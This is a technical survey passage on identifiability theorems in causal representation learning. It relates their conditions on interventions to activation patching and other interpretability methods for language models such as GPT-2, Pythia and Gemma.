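Since *z*₁ + *z*₂ is ε₁, the rival latents are independent in both environments. Both models give *x*₁ and *x*₂ variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16 in the baseline, and 8, 6.25 and −7 after the intervention. If the noise is Gaussian, the data cannot distinguish the two models, so the researcher cannot tell whether one latent causes the other.

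The intervention on *z*₂ does identify *z*₂. Let Θ₀ and Θ₁ be the inverses of the two covariance matrices. Their difference is

$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of (1, 1), and *x*₁ + *x*₂ is *z*₂. Squires and colleagues prove that this difference has rank 1 (all its rows are multiples of one row) when the target has no parents, and rank 2 when it has parents. The researcher can therefore recognise an intervention on a latent without parents and recover that latent first.

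A hard intervention on *z*₁ provides the missing information. Suppose it replaces *z*₁'s mechanism with fresh noise of variance 1, changing the variances to 8 and 5 and the covariance to −6. Now *z*₁ must be independent of *z*₂, so the researcher looks for the combination of *x*₁ and *x*₂ that is uncorrelated with *x*₁ + *x*₂, and finds *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, which equals 2*z*₁. In the baseline, the same search gives 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, which equals 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂), the rival's blend. With more latents, Squires and colleagues work down the graph, handling each latent after its parents.

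What the researcher can learn depends on which latent has no intervention. If the only intervention is a hard one on *z*₁, the researcher can infer from the rank of 2 that *z*₁ has a parent, and so learns the direction of the arrow. Preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the mixing would still be ambiguous.

These counts assume that the researcher knows each environment's covariances exactly. In simulations with five latents, errors fell as the number of samples rose from 2,500 to 250,000. Squires and colleagues then built a more realistic model from measurements of gene activity in lung cancer cells. Its links were weaker, so they tested recovery with 1 million to 100 million samples, although the original dataset had only 90,000 cells.

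### The blend that soft interventions leave

Suppose the second intervention on *z*₁ is soft and changes its mechanism to *z*₁ = −0.5*z*₂ + ε₁. For any number *c*, the rival variable *z*₁ + *cz*₂ depends on *z*₂ with weight *c* − 1 in the baseline and *c* − 0.5 after the intervention. This change is also a soft intervention on a single hidden variable, so every *c* fits the data equally well. After a hard intervention, the rival depends on *z*₂ with weight *c*, so only *c* = 0 is consistent with the assumption that the intervention cut the link to *z*₂.

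No number of soft interventions on *z*₁ can remove this ambiguity, because each one only changes the weight. In a longer chain, soft interventions can remove some of it. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić et al., 2023) considers the chain *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃. With one soft intervention per latent, the recovered version of *z*₃ may blend all three latents. Six sufficiently varied soft interventions on *z*₃ remove *z*₁ from the blend, but *z*₂ remains.

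*Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) gives a worst case in which the number of single-node soft interventions needed to remove that much ambiguity grows with the square of the number of latents, even under linear mixing. Its general result leaves less ambiguity than mixing with all ancestors, because a latent can mix only with parents that are also parents of all its children. In the chain, *z*₃ has no children, so it can mix with its parent *z*₂ but not with *z*₁.

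Soft interventions also reveal less about the graph when the links are linear. Squires and colleagues recover only which latents are ancestors of which, so in the chain they could not tell whether *z*₁ also acts on *z*₃ directly. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) recovers the whole graph from one soft intervention per latent when the links are sufficiently nonlinear. It uses the score, the gradient of the log-density. Intervening on one latent changes the score only in the coordinates of that latent and its parents, whereas a wrong unmixing tends to spread the change over more coordinates, so the method chooses the unmixing under which the fewest coordinates change. The recovered latents are still partly mixed with others, and hard interventions remove this mixing.

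Interventions that change only the noise are even weaker. If the environments differ only in the variances of the noises, then *x* is a mixture of independent noises in all of them. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that every causal graph then fits the data, because a researcher can build latents from these noises with any arrows between them.

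### Nonlinear mixing

The same paper shows that one intervention per latent is still enough under nonlinear mixing if the latents are linearly related with Gaussian noise, and that fewer would not be enough in general. Do-interventions work under linear mixing, but the proof for nonlinear mixing has to exclude them.

Liang and colleagues allow the links to have any form but assume that the researcher knows the graph and the target of each intervention. One hard intervention per latent is then enough to recover every latent up to its own rescaling. If a latent with a parent has no intervention, recovery is impossible, so knowing the graph does not reduce the number of interventions needed.

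For independent latents, where the graph has no arrows, the count falls by one. Three latents need a baseline and two single-node interventions, or three environments, compared with seven under the variability condition. Fewer environments are enough because the researcher knows that only one latent changed in each intervention. The researcher doesn't need to know which one, provided each environment has a different target. If the graph has arrows and the targets are completely unknown, Liang and colleagues find strong limits on what anyone can recover.

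The intervention must also change the mechanism almost everywhere, a condition Liang and colleagues call interventional discrepancy. For given values of the target's parents, the slope of the target's log-density must differ before and after the intervention at almost every point. If the variance of a Gaussian latent rises from 1 to 4, the slope changes from −*z* to −*z*/4. The two are equal only at zero, so the condition holds.

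The counterexample has two independent latents, with one intervention on each. The baseline density and the two interventional densities are flat and equal over the same square. Because they are flat, the points inside a circle within that square can be rotated about its centre without changing any of the three distributions. The angle of rotation depends on a point's distance from the centre and falls to zero at the circle's edge. This rotation mixes the two latents. Each intervention does change its target's distribution, but only outside the circle.

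When the researcher knows neither the graph nor the targets, the proven count rises to two hard interventions per latent. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that this is enough for any number of latents, and that one per latent is enough when there are only two latents. The paper also conjectures that one per latent is enough in general, so the second intervention may be needed only for the proof.

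*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) requires two hard interventions per latent but allows them to be uncoupled, meaning the researcher need not know which two environments share a target. Three latents would need six interventions, whereas Liang and colleagues need three because they already know the graph.

### Do-interventions on several latents at once

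Many real interventions affect several latents at once. Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023) show in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* that this can be an advantage. In their example, *z*₁ causes *z*₂, and both cause *z*₃. Each of three environments uses do-interventions to hold a different pair of the three latents constant, so only one latent varies. After mixing, all three observed coordinates vary in every environment. The total number of varying coordinates across environments is therefore three for the true latents and nine for the mixtures. Bing and colleagues prove that any linear unmixing with as few varying coordinates as the true latents recovers them up to order and scale.

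The theorem requires that for every two latents *i* and *j*, some environment fixes *i* but not *j* and another fixes *j* but not *i*. Sets of targets with this property are called strongly separating. One way to build them for 16 latents is to number the latents from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary. For each digit, one environment fixes all latents with a 0 there, and another fixes all latents with a 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so the two environments for that digit separate them. This takes 2⌈log₂ 16⌉ = 8 environments (the brackets mean rounding up), compared with 16 for single-node interventions.

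Bing and colleagues describe 2⌈log *d*⌉ as the minimum number of environments, but that can't be exact, because it gives four for three latents and their own example uses three. For 16 latents the formula gives eight, but six are enough. There are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six, so each latent can be fixed in a different set of three, and any two of these sets each contain an environment that the other lacks. The number of environments still grows only logarithmically with the number of latents, which is the important part of the result.

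### Why random values break the shortcut

The shortcut fails if the interventions leave their targets random. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) shows that strongly separating sets of hard interventions cannot identify the latents in general. Two latents are enough to see why. The formula gives two environments, one for each latent. If a do-intervention fixes *z*₁, only *z*₂ varies, so the observations lie on a line in the direction of *z*₂'s column of the mixing matrix. The other environment reveals *z*₁'s column in the same way.

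With hard interventions, both latents vary in both environments, which gives two covariance matrices. The eigenvector calculation for independent latents always finds two independent latents that account for both matrices, whether or not *z*₂ really causes *z*₁. Adding the baseline solves the problem but brings the total to three environments, the same number as in the theorem of Squires and colleagues with one hard intervention per latent.

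Varici and colleagues replace strong separation with a different condition. For each environment, write a list with a 1 for every target and a 0 for every other latent. Among *d* latents, *d* of these lists must be linearly independent. For three latents with the targets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, they are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which qualify. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes in the score that interventions on single latents would cause. The three environments give Δ₁ + Δ₂, Δ₁ + Δ₃ and Δ₂ + Δ₃, and

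$$(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) + (\Delta_1 + \Delta_3) - (\Delta_2 + \Delta_3) = 2\Delta_1$$

The researcher can therefore reconstruct a single-node intervention that nobody carried out. This works only if a latent receives the same new mechanism in every environment that targets it, since otherwise the two copies of Δ₂ would not cancel. Because the targets are unknown, the algorithm must search combinations with whole-number weights, and in the worst case the search grows exponentially with the number of latents.

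Hard interventions recover the latents up to order and scale, while soft interventions leave each latent blended with its ancestors. Meeting the condition for 16 latents takes 16 interventions and a baseline, which is no fewer than single-node interventions require, but the researcher no longer has to intervene on one latent at a time.

Varici and colleagues tested the algorithm on four to eight latents with 100,000 samples per environment. Under hard interventions, the average correlation between recovered and true latents fell from 0.98 to about 0.87 as the number of latents grew. They describe it as above 0.90 in all cases, but their table has lower values for eight latents. Closely related studies of single-node interventions also used at most eight latents, so these methods have been tested only at a very small scale.

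### Few environments and limited data

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) again uses a logarithmic number of environments, with linear mixing, linear links and unknown targets. Its interventions set the targets to zero and remove the targets' noise, so they behave like do-interventions and avoid the counterexample for random targets. The paper also assumes strongly separating sets and a baseline.

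Suppose there are four latents and four environments, which set {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4} to zero. In the first environment, the observations vary only in the plane spanned by the mixing matrix's columns for *z*₃ and *z*₄. In the third, they vary only in the plane spanned by the columns for *z*₂ and *z*₄. The two planes intersect in the line spanned by the column for *z*₄. The researcher can recover the other three columns in the same way. The researcher doesn't need to know the targets in advance, because the dimension of the overlap for any group of environments equals the number of untouched latents they share, and these counts are enough to work out the targets.

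Most of the theorems in this area assume unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues also bound the error with finite samples. With *n* samples in total, *p* observed variables and at most *r* untouched latents in an environment, the error in the mixing matrix (averaged over its columns) is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{r \log(pn)}{n}}$$

Halving this bound takes a little more than four times as many samples. Under the only earlier bound they know of, by Acartürk and colleagues for single-node interventions, the error shrinks as *n*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many. Recovering the graph is harder than recovering the mixing matrix. It requires every causal link to be stronger than a threshold of order √(*d*² log(*pn*)/*n*), so if the number of latents doubles, detecting links of the same strength takes roughly four times the data. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they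 show how the required data grows but don't give a sample size for a particular problem.

### Interventions on random targets

Lee and colleagues write that the targets don't need careful design in advance, but the sets must still be strongly separating. Suppose there are ten latents and each environment fixes each latent independently with probability 1/2. An environment fixes *i* but not *j* with probability 1/4, so all *K* environments fail to do so with probability (3/4)^*K*. With 27 environments, the chance that they fail for any of the 90 ordered pairs is at most 90 × (3/4)²⁷, or about 0.04. So 27 random environments are strongly separating with a probability of at least 95%. A careful design needs only five, because five environments form ten pairs, and each latent can be fixed in a different pair.

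Soft interventions on random targets are much less informative. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, study environments that each draw new noise variances for two latents and leave the links alone. They divide the latents into a stable group, which is never a target, and an unstable one. For every unstable latent, they repeatedly pick a random partner from the same group. The mixing is polynomial. If the number of interventions for each latent is more than

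$$t = \frac{\log(d/\delta)}{\log\left(1/(1 - 1/(2d))\right)}$$

then the method separates the stable group from the rest with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten latents and δ = 0.05, this is log 200 / log(1/0.95) = 5.298/0.0513, or about 103.3. So the guarantee requires 104 interventions per latent, or about 1,040 environments by the paper's count.

Even then, the researcher recovers the stable latents only as a group, still mixed together, and learns less about the unstable ones. The number is an upper limit from a proof, so fewer interventions might work in practice. It also covers a harder case than the one with 27 environments above, because the interventions change only the noise and the mixing is nonlinear.

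Liang and colleagues also find that interventions on several latents at once tend to identify them only as a group. In the chain of three latents, one hard intervention on *z*₁ and three different ones on *z*₂ and *z*₃ jointly recover *z*₁, but recover *z*₂ and *z*₃ only as a pair. If the latents are independent, *m* varied interventions on a group of *m* latents separate the group from the others, and 2*m* can recover each member. The 2*m* result is the variability condition applied to one group instead of all the latents.

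### What counts as sufficiently diverse

These theorems all ask for diverse interventions, but they mean different things by it. Some conditions concern which latents the environments target. Strong separation and linear independence are both of this type, and neither implies the other:

| Targets in four environments | Strongly separating | Linearly independent |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | yes | yes |
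| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} | yes | no |
| {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4} | no | yes |

In the second row, the first two lists of targets add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the last two, so the lists are linearly dependent. The theorem of Varici and colleagues for hard interventions therefore does not apply, but do-interventions on these sets identify all four latents under linear mixing. The theorem does cover the third row, but do-interventions would fail there because *z*₁ is constant in every environment, so the observations never vary along its column of the mixing matrix.

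Other conditions concern how each mechanism changes. Lee and colleagues need the baseline at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ from latent to latent. Without this, they could still recover the latents but not the graph. Ahuja and colleagues draw the new variances from a continuous distribution, so exact coincidences between latents have probability zero.

Varici and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, require an intervention to change the score in the directions of a latent and its parent by amounts whose ratio is not constant. In the two-latent example, if an intervention on *z*₁ = −*z*₂ + ε₁ changes only the variance of ε₁, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the condition fails. The same intervention satisfies the discrepancy condition of Liang and colleagues because it changes the slope of the log-density in *z*₁. Their theorem can apply because the researcher already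 knows that *z*₂ causes *z*₁, but the intervention is soft, so the recovered *z*₁ may still contain some of *z*₂.

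## Which conditions of the theorems activation patching meets

The theorems assume that a researcher has recordings of a process but cannot look inside it. A researcher who patches a network can read all its weights, choose every input and repeat any run exactly. But even after a patch shows that an attention head matters, the researcher still doesn't know which variable the head carries, such as the repeated name or the place where that name first occurred, because the head's output is a list of unlabeled numbers.

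### Latents, environments and mixing in a network

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a causal model in which the input determines the first layer's activations and each layer's activations determine the next's, up to the output. A patch replaces one of these values during a run. The only randomness comes from the choice of inputs and patches. Because the researcher can see every variable, there is nothing for the theorems to identify at this level.

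Latents become relevant when a researcher asks what the activations represent. If concepts are the latents behind a layer's activations, as Joshi and colleagues propose, then the mixing function is how the network encodes those concepts, and an environment is a set of prompts. The clean prompts form the baseline environment, and each counterfactual family adds another in which some variables have a new distribution.

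This part of the transfer needs no new proof. If recorded activations meet a theorem's conditions, its conclusion follows, whether the numbers come from microphones or from GPT-2. How well they meet the conditions varies:

| What the theorems assume | What a patching study offers | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The same mixing function in every environment | The same weights for every prompt | good for ordinary prompts, poor for noised or patched runs |
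| Observations that preserve all the latents | The activations of a whole layer or of one head | plausible for a layer, unlikely for a head |
| Linear mixing, in the theorems about several targets at once | Activations that may encode variables as directions | a working hypothesis with known exceptions |
| Latents with random variation of their own and, in many theorems, a smooth density | Names and positions, which are discrete and often determine one another | poor |
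| Targets that cover every latent | One or a few counterfactual families | unknown, because the latents are unknown |
| Unlimited samples | As many prompts as the researcher can generate | good |

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, assuming exact arithmetic, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activations in every layer. A layer can therefore preserve all the information in the prompt, though perhaps in a form that is hard to read.

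The fourth row is a more serious mismatch. In an IOI prompt, the three name slots determine which name occurs twice and where it first occurs, so neither variable has any randomness of its own. The first position also takes only two values. Several of the theorems compare slopes of log-densities, which such variables don't have.

A patched run fits the theorems' conditions less well than a recorded run does. In the theorems, an intervention changes a latent and the mixing function then produces the observations, whereas a patch changes the observations directly. The theorems also include nothing that corresponds to the model's output, so they don't use the patching score. That score shows whether later layers use whatever the patch changed, but it doesn't identify the changed variable. Treating one patch as one intervention on a latent is therefore an analogy.

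### What one patch moves

Grant and colleagues point out that patching single neurons is a special case of patching a subspace, a chosen set of directions in the activation. Patching a whole head replaces its output along every direction it can write to. But the patch only has an effect where the two runs differ, so its targets are the variables that the head stores and that differ between the two prompts.

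Duplicate token heads, for example, store two variables: whether a name has occurred before and where. Patching such a head changes only the position if "Mary" replaces the second "John", but changes both variables if three unrelated names replace the originals.

The theorem closest to activation patching is Varici and colleagues' result for interventions on several unknown latents. It fits patching in that the researcher knows which component changed but not which variables. It also assumes that the mixing is linear, that the sets of targets vary enough, and that a latent gets the same new mechanism each time it is a target. A study that combines counterfactual families can easily break the last condition, because random names and swapped names give the repeated name different distributions.

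Other theorems allow unknown targets only if each intervention has a single target, as in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. Liang and colleagues show that when the targets are entirely unknown, models that fit the data equally well may assign the same intervention to different variables.

It is also unclear whether a patch is a hard or a soft intervention. It cuts the component off from its own inputs, as a hard intervention would, but researchers usually build the corrupted prompt from the clean one. If they replace the second "John" with "Mary" because Mary is the clean prompt's indirect object, the new value still depends on the clean prompt's names. Statistically, that is a soft intervention, which can leave a latent blended with its ancestors. Drawing the corrupted prompt independently of the clean one would remove the dependence.

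The template averages that Wang and colleagues used for knockouts are closer to do-interventions, because within a template they fix everything the head stores. Bing and colleagues' result for do-interventions on several latents still may not apply, because the average of many activations may be a state that no sentence produces.

### Why the interventions cannot simply be counted

Researchers can follow the rule "one intervention per latent" only if they know how many latents there are, and nobody has a list of the latents in a language model. The number of patches can't be used in place of the number of latents. The usual experiment of patching each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small tests 144 places for the effect of one change to the prompt. In the theorems' terms, the 144 patches use a baseline and one other environment.

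*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) gives conditions under which the number of latents can be learned from interventional data. Its example is an experiment that silences each gene in the genome and measures the activity of the others in single cells. There, the latents are cellular programs, groups of genes that work together. The same theorems let researchers predict the effects of untested combinations of interventions.

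A gene screen can work through every gene, whereas patching every head still misses any variable that has the same value in both prompts.

Many researchers think that language models represent variables, or features, as directions and have more features than dimensions, which they call superposition. A linear mixing function of this kind cannot be inverted without further assumptions, such as that only a few features are active at a time.

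Superposition also makes it harder to change one variable alone. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse a model in which each feature has a direction of length 1 and the network reads a feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. If two directions have an overlap (dot product) of 0.1, raising one feature by 10 changes the reading of the other by 1. They prove an upper limit on the average output error after such an intervention. One part of that limit grows with the square of the change and with the mean squared overlap.

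Miller and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap between features and adapted the language model Gemma 2 2B around it. In one word problem, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" turned the letter writer into Aquaman, and the model still reached the right answer, 624. Accuracy on a standard set of word problems did not fall as the penalty rose. This is a promising way to build a model whose variables a researcher can change one at a time. Because the model was retrained, the results do not show that the original model had such variables.

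### States that no value of the variables produces

Gaussian noise violates the assumption of a shared mixing function. An ordinary prompt gives *x* = *f*(*z*), but a noised embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so there may be no *z* that produces the resulting activations. Counting the noise as extra latents would preserve the formula, but it would add 768 latents for each noised token in GPT-2 small. The heads that behaved oddly under noise were responding to inputs outside both the theory and the training data.

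Token replacement avoids this in the corrupted run but not always in the patched one. In Grant and colleagues' example, two points lie on a disc but their combination falls outside it. The deep learning book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such states among the main risks of patching, along with correlated variables that a patch moves together, several circuits for one behaviour, and explanations that cover only a narrow dataset. Its suggested remedies include patching in unrelated states as a control and testing on held-out families of prompts.

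### What a patching researcher has in addition

The researcher can run the network as many times as they want. Squires and colleagues tested recovery with far more samples than their gene dataset contained, but running a million IOI prompts requires only computing time.

A patching study also records both the clean and the corrupted run in each pair. A biologist who silences a gene usually has to compare different cells, because measuring a cell destroys it. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that, under assumptions they describe as mild, samples paired before and after random, unknown interventions identify the causal variables and the links between them without labels. A clean prompt and its corrupted version look much like such a pair.

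The theorem assumes random interventions, but a counterfactual family applies one rule to every prompt. A thousand pairs in which "Mary" replaces the second "John" are therefore a thousand repetitions of one kind of intervention. The theorem is a better guide to studies that mix many families than to the usual study, which uses one.

Being able to rerun the network also matters for which causal claims patching can support. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which distinguishes associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. They class patching results as interventional evidence. A claim that a component was necessary for the answer to one prompt is counterfactual, and they write that such a claim requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed.

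For activations, the network is that model, because the researcher can run the same prompt without the head and see whether the answer changes. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning. It seems to do so for claims about a named component in a named run. For claims about concepts, such as what the network would have answered if the review had been negative, the researcher must first know which change to the activations corresponds to a negative review.

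### Sentiment and topic

Joshi and colleagues argue that what a researcher can identify depends on the interactions available. In their example, two iron filings look alike and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and a researcher can tell them apart only with a magnet. In a patching study, the available interactions include the families of counterfactual inputs it uses.

The same limit applies to their example of sentiment and topic that always change together. Suppose that an activation is *a* = *s***u** + *t***v**, where *s* is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and *t* is +1 for a film and −1 for a hotel. If all the positive reviews are about films and all the negative ones about hotels, the difference between a clean and a corrupted activation is always

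$$a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}} = \pm 2(\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v})$$

Patching this difference may change the output greatly, but the researcher cannot tell how much of the effect is due to sentiment. More reviews of the same kind do not help, since any way of splitting **u** + **v** into two vectors fits them equally well. The theorems' negative result applies directly here. Adding a positive review of a hotel would distinguish between the possible splits.

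Whether variables need to be separated depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may need only a group of related variables, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs each variable separately. Separating **u** from **v** is necessary to claim that a head detects sentiment, but not to claim that it responds to the difference between two sets of reviews.

They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They call this a pilot study and attribute the gap more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

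### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that papers state their assumptions, as econometrics papers do. A paper would say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports the claim. It would then list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. For activation patching, Lin and Liu name three assumptions:

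- The patched components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.
- The metric captures the property of interest.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, though six discussed assumptions in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so partially. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which would rarely show whether a paper had one. The evidence that papers lack these sections therefore comes from the ten papers, which they chose deliberately and a single coder read.

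The coding also seems strict in places. It records no test of assumptions in the work of Wang and colleagues, although they searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete and reported large gaps. The proposal is still sensible, however common the problem is. But the list omits an assumption that is important for patching, as much of the evidence on corrupted inputs shows. The clean and corrupted inputs must differ in the variable the researcher names and in no other variable that the component stores.

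### Features that do not interact but still affect several concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard methods find directions in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B that change one concept at a time. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could vary how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

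Several types of sparse autoencoder, including the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learned features that looked well separated by correlational measures. Most features responded to a single concept, although fully capturing a concept generally took about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. A feature's selectivity is the size of its effect on its own concept value divided by the summed effects on the values of the other concepts. The table gives average selectivity at two levels of correlation between the chosen pair of values:

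| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended one. They are spread over the seven to nine values of the other concepts, so each averages roughly 40% to 50% of the intended effect, which is a lot for features that had looked clean. Setting activations to five times the maximum may exaggerate the unintended effects, because no natural sentence produces such an activation.

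In the result most directly relevant to patching, Mueller and colleagues steered two features in one run and compared the effect with the sum of the two separate effects, this time at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The two agreed almost perfectly (*R*² between 0.98 and 1.00). The features did not interact, yet each affected several concepts.

In the theorems' terms, these interventions acted on several variables at once, and their effects added up. Additive effects therefore don't show that an intervention has a single target. Finding no interaction effect between two heads in a patching study gives no information about how many variables each head carries. Mueller and colleagues caution that their sentences cover a narrow range of text and only four concepts.

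### Networks with many valid explanations

The comparison so far assumes that there is one right set of variables to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron.

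They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that respond to interchange interventions exactly as one of the algorithms predicts. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

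The counts can overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count as two explanations. The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues had many different edges, yet they worked in each other's place. But this does not explain the perfect match to two algorithms. More varied counterfactual inputs could not resolve that conflict either, because XOR has only four inputs apart from added noise.

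Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell when they trained one network on up to four logic gates at once. This fits the general lesson of the theorems that a network with more tasks has fewer possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that unique explanations may require strong constraints that might not be realistic.

Sutter and colleagues show how much depends on one such constraint, the usual restriction to linear alignment maps. An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations so that one block of numbers stands for one variable of an algorithm. To test whether a network implements the algorithm, researchers often train such a map, swap that block between two runs, map back, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

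Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as text is
- different inputs give different activations in every layer
- some activation in each layer can produce any given output
- the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in order

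Roughly, the activation then works as a label for its prompt, and a flexible enough map can use the label to bring about whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn the map from limited data.

Experiments suggest that nonlinear maps can often fit an algorithm to a network even when the network cannot do the task. On IOI, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out interventions in randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot do IOI. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed how well the model did the task. This resembles the impossibility theorem for unrestricted mixing functions, but it concerns how a network fits an algorithm, not distributions of latents.

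Ordinary activation patching uses no learned map, so Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not affect its scores. The theorem does undermine inferring from a score that the network represents a particular variable, if the researcher found that variable with a flexible map. Varied counterfactual inputs are not enough to support that inference unless the researcher also assumes some limit on how the network may encode the variable. Researchers usually assume the encoding is linear, but Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly.

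Another response is to aim for a weaker result. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an interpretation without identifying it. They generate variants of each model by altering components that do not matter to the behaviour, then check whether the two models can be told apart by their variants' activations.

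On a toy task with six known solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, the average agreement score was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between the two types. For IOI, it was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. However, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier circuit studies to decide which IOI components do not matter. If a component is missing from a circuit only because the corrupted inputs left its activation unchanged, altering it could change the interpretation that the variants should share.

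## Choosing counterfactual inputs that separate two variables

Most of the identification theorems don't assume that a researcher knows what each intervention changed, but someone who writes corrupted prompts usually does. In "John and Mary [...], Mary", the researcher can see that a different name is repeated and that its first occurrence is in a different position. The difficulty is choosing corruptions that separate the effects of these two changes. Adding more prompts will not help if every corrupted prompt changes both variables together in the same way.

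### A component that stores a position and a name

In a simple example, a component stores a position *p* and a name *t*, each either 0 or 1, and adds 2*p* + *t* to the model's output. A researcher wants to find the weights 2 and 1, using clean prompts in which both variables are 0.

A counterfactual family that changes both *p* and *t* to 1 moves the output by 3. Any pair of weights that sums to 3 fits this result, such as 2 and 1 or 3 and 0. A family that changes only *p* moves the output by 2, so *p* has a weight of 2 and *t* has the remaining 1.

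Subtraction works here because the two effects are additive. Suppose the component instead adds 2*p* + *t* + 0.5*pt*, so that the two variables interact. The same families now give 3.5 and 2, and subtraction gives 1.5 for *t*, although changing *t* alone moves the output by only 1. The researcher cannot detect this error from the two scores, because an additive component with weights 2 and 1.5 would produce the same scores. A third family that changes only *t* gives 1, so the researcher can attribute the remaining 0.5 to the interaction.

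| Family | Change in *p* | Change in *t* | Change in *pt* | Score for 2*p* + *t* | Score for 2*p* + *t* + 0.5*pt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| changes only *p* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| changes only *t* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### A rank condition for counterfactual families

The same reasoning covers any number of variables. Make a table with one row for each family and one column for each variable or interaction that might matter, and enter how much the family changes it. If *c* is an entry in this table and *w* an unknown weight, the score of family *f* is

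$$\text{score}_f = \sum_j c_{fj}\, w_j$$

The scores determine all the weights if and only if the table's rank equals its number of columns, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The additive example has two columns, so the first row alone, with rank 1, is not enough, but the first two rows, with rank 2, are. The interaction adds a third column, so all three rows are needed, and together they are enough.

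This is the usual condition for solving a system of linear equations. Varici and colleagues' theorem on several unknown targets puts a similar requirement on the lists of targets. For *k* binary variables and one fixed clean state, estimating every possible interaction takes 2^*k* − 1 families, or 31 for five variables. If the researcher allows only pairwise interactions, five variables need 15 families.

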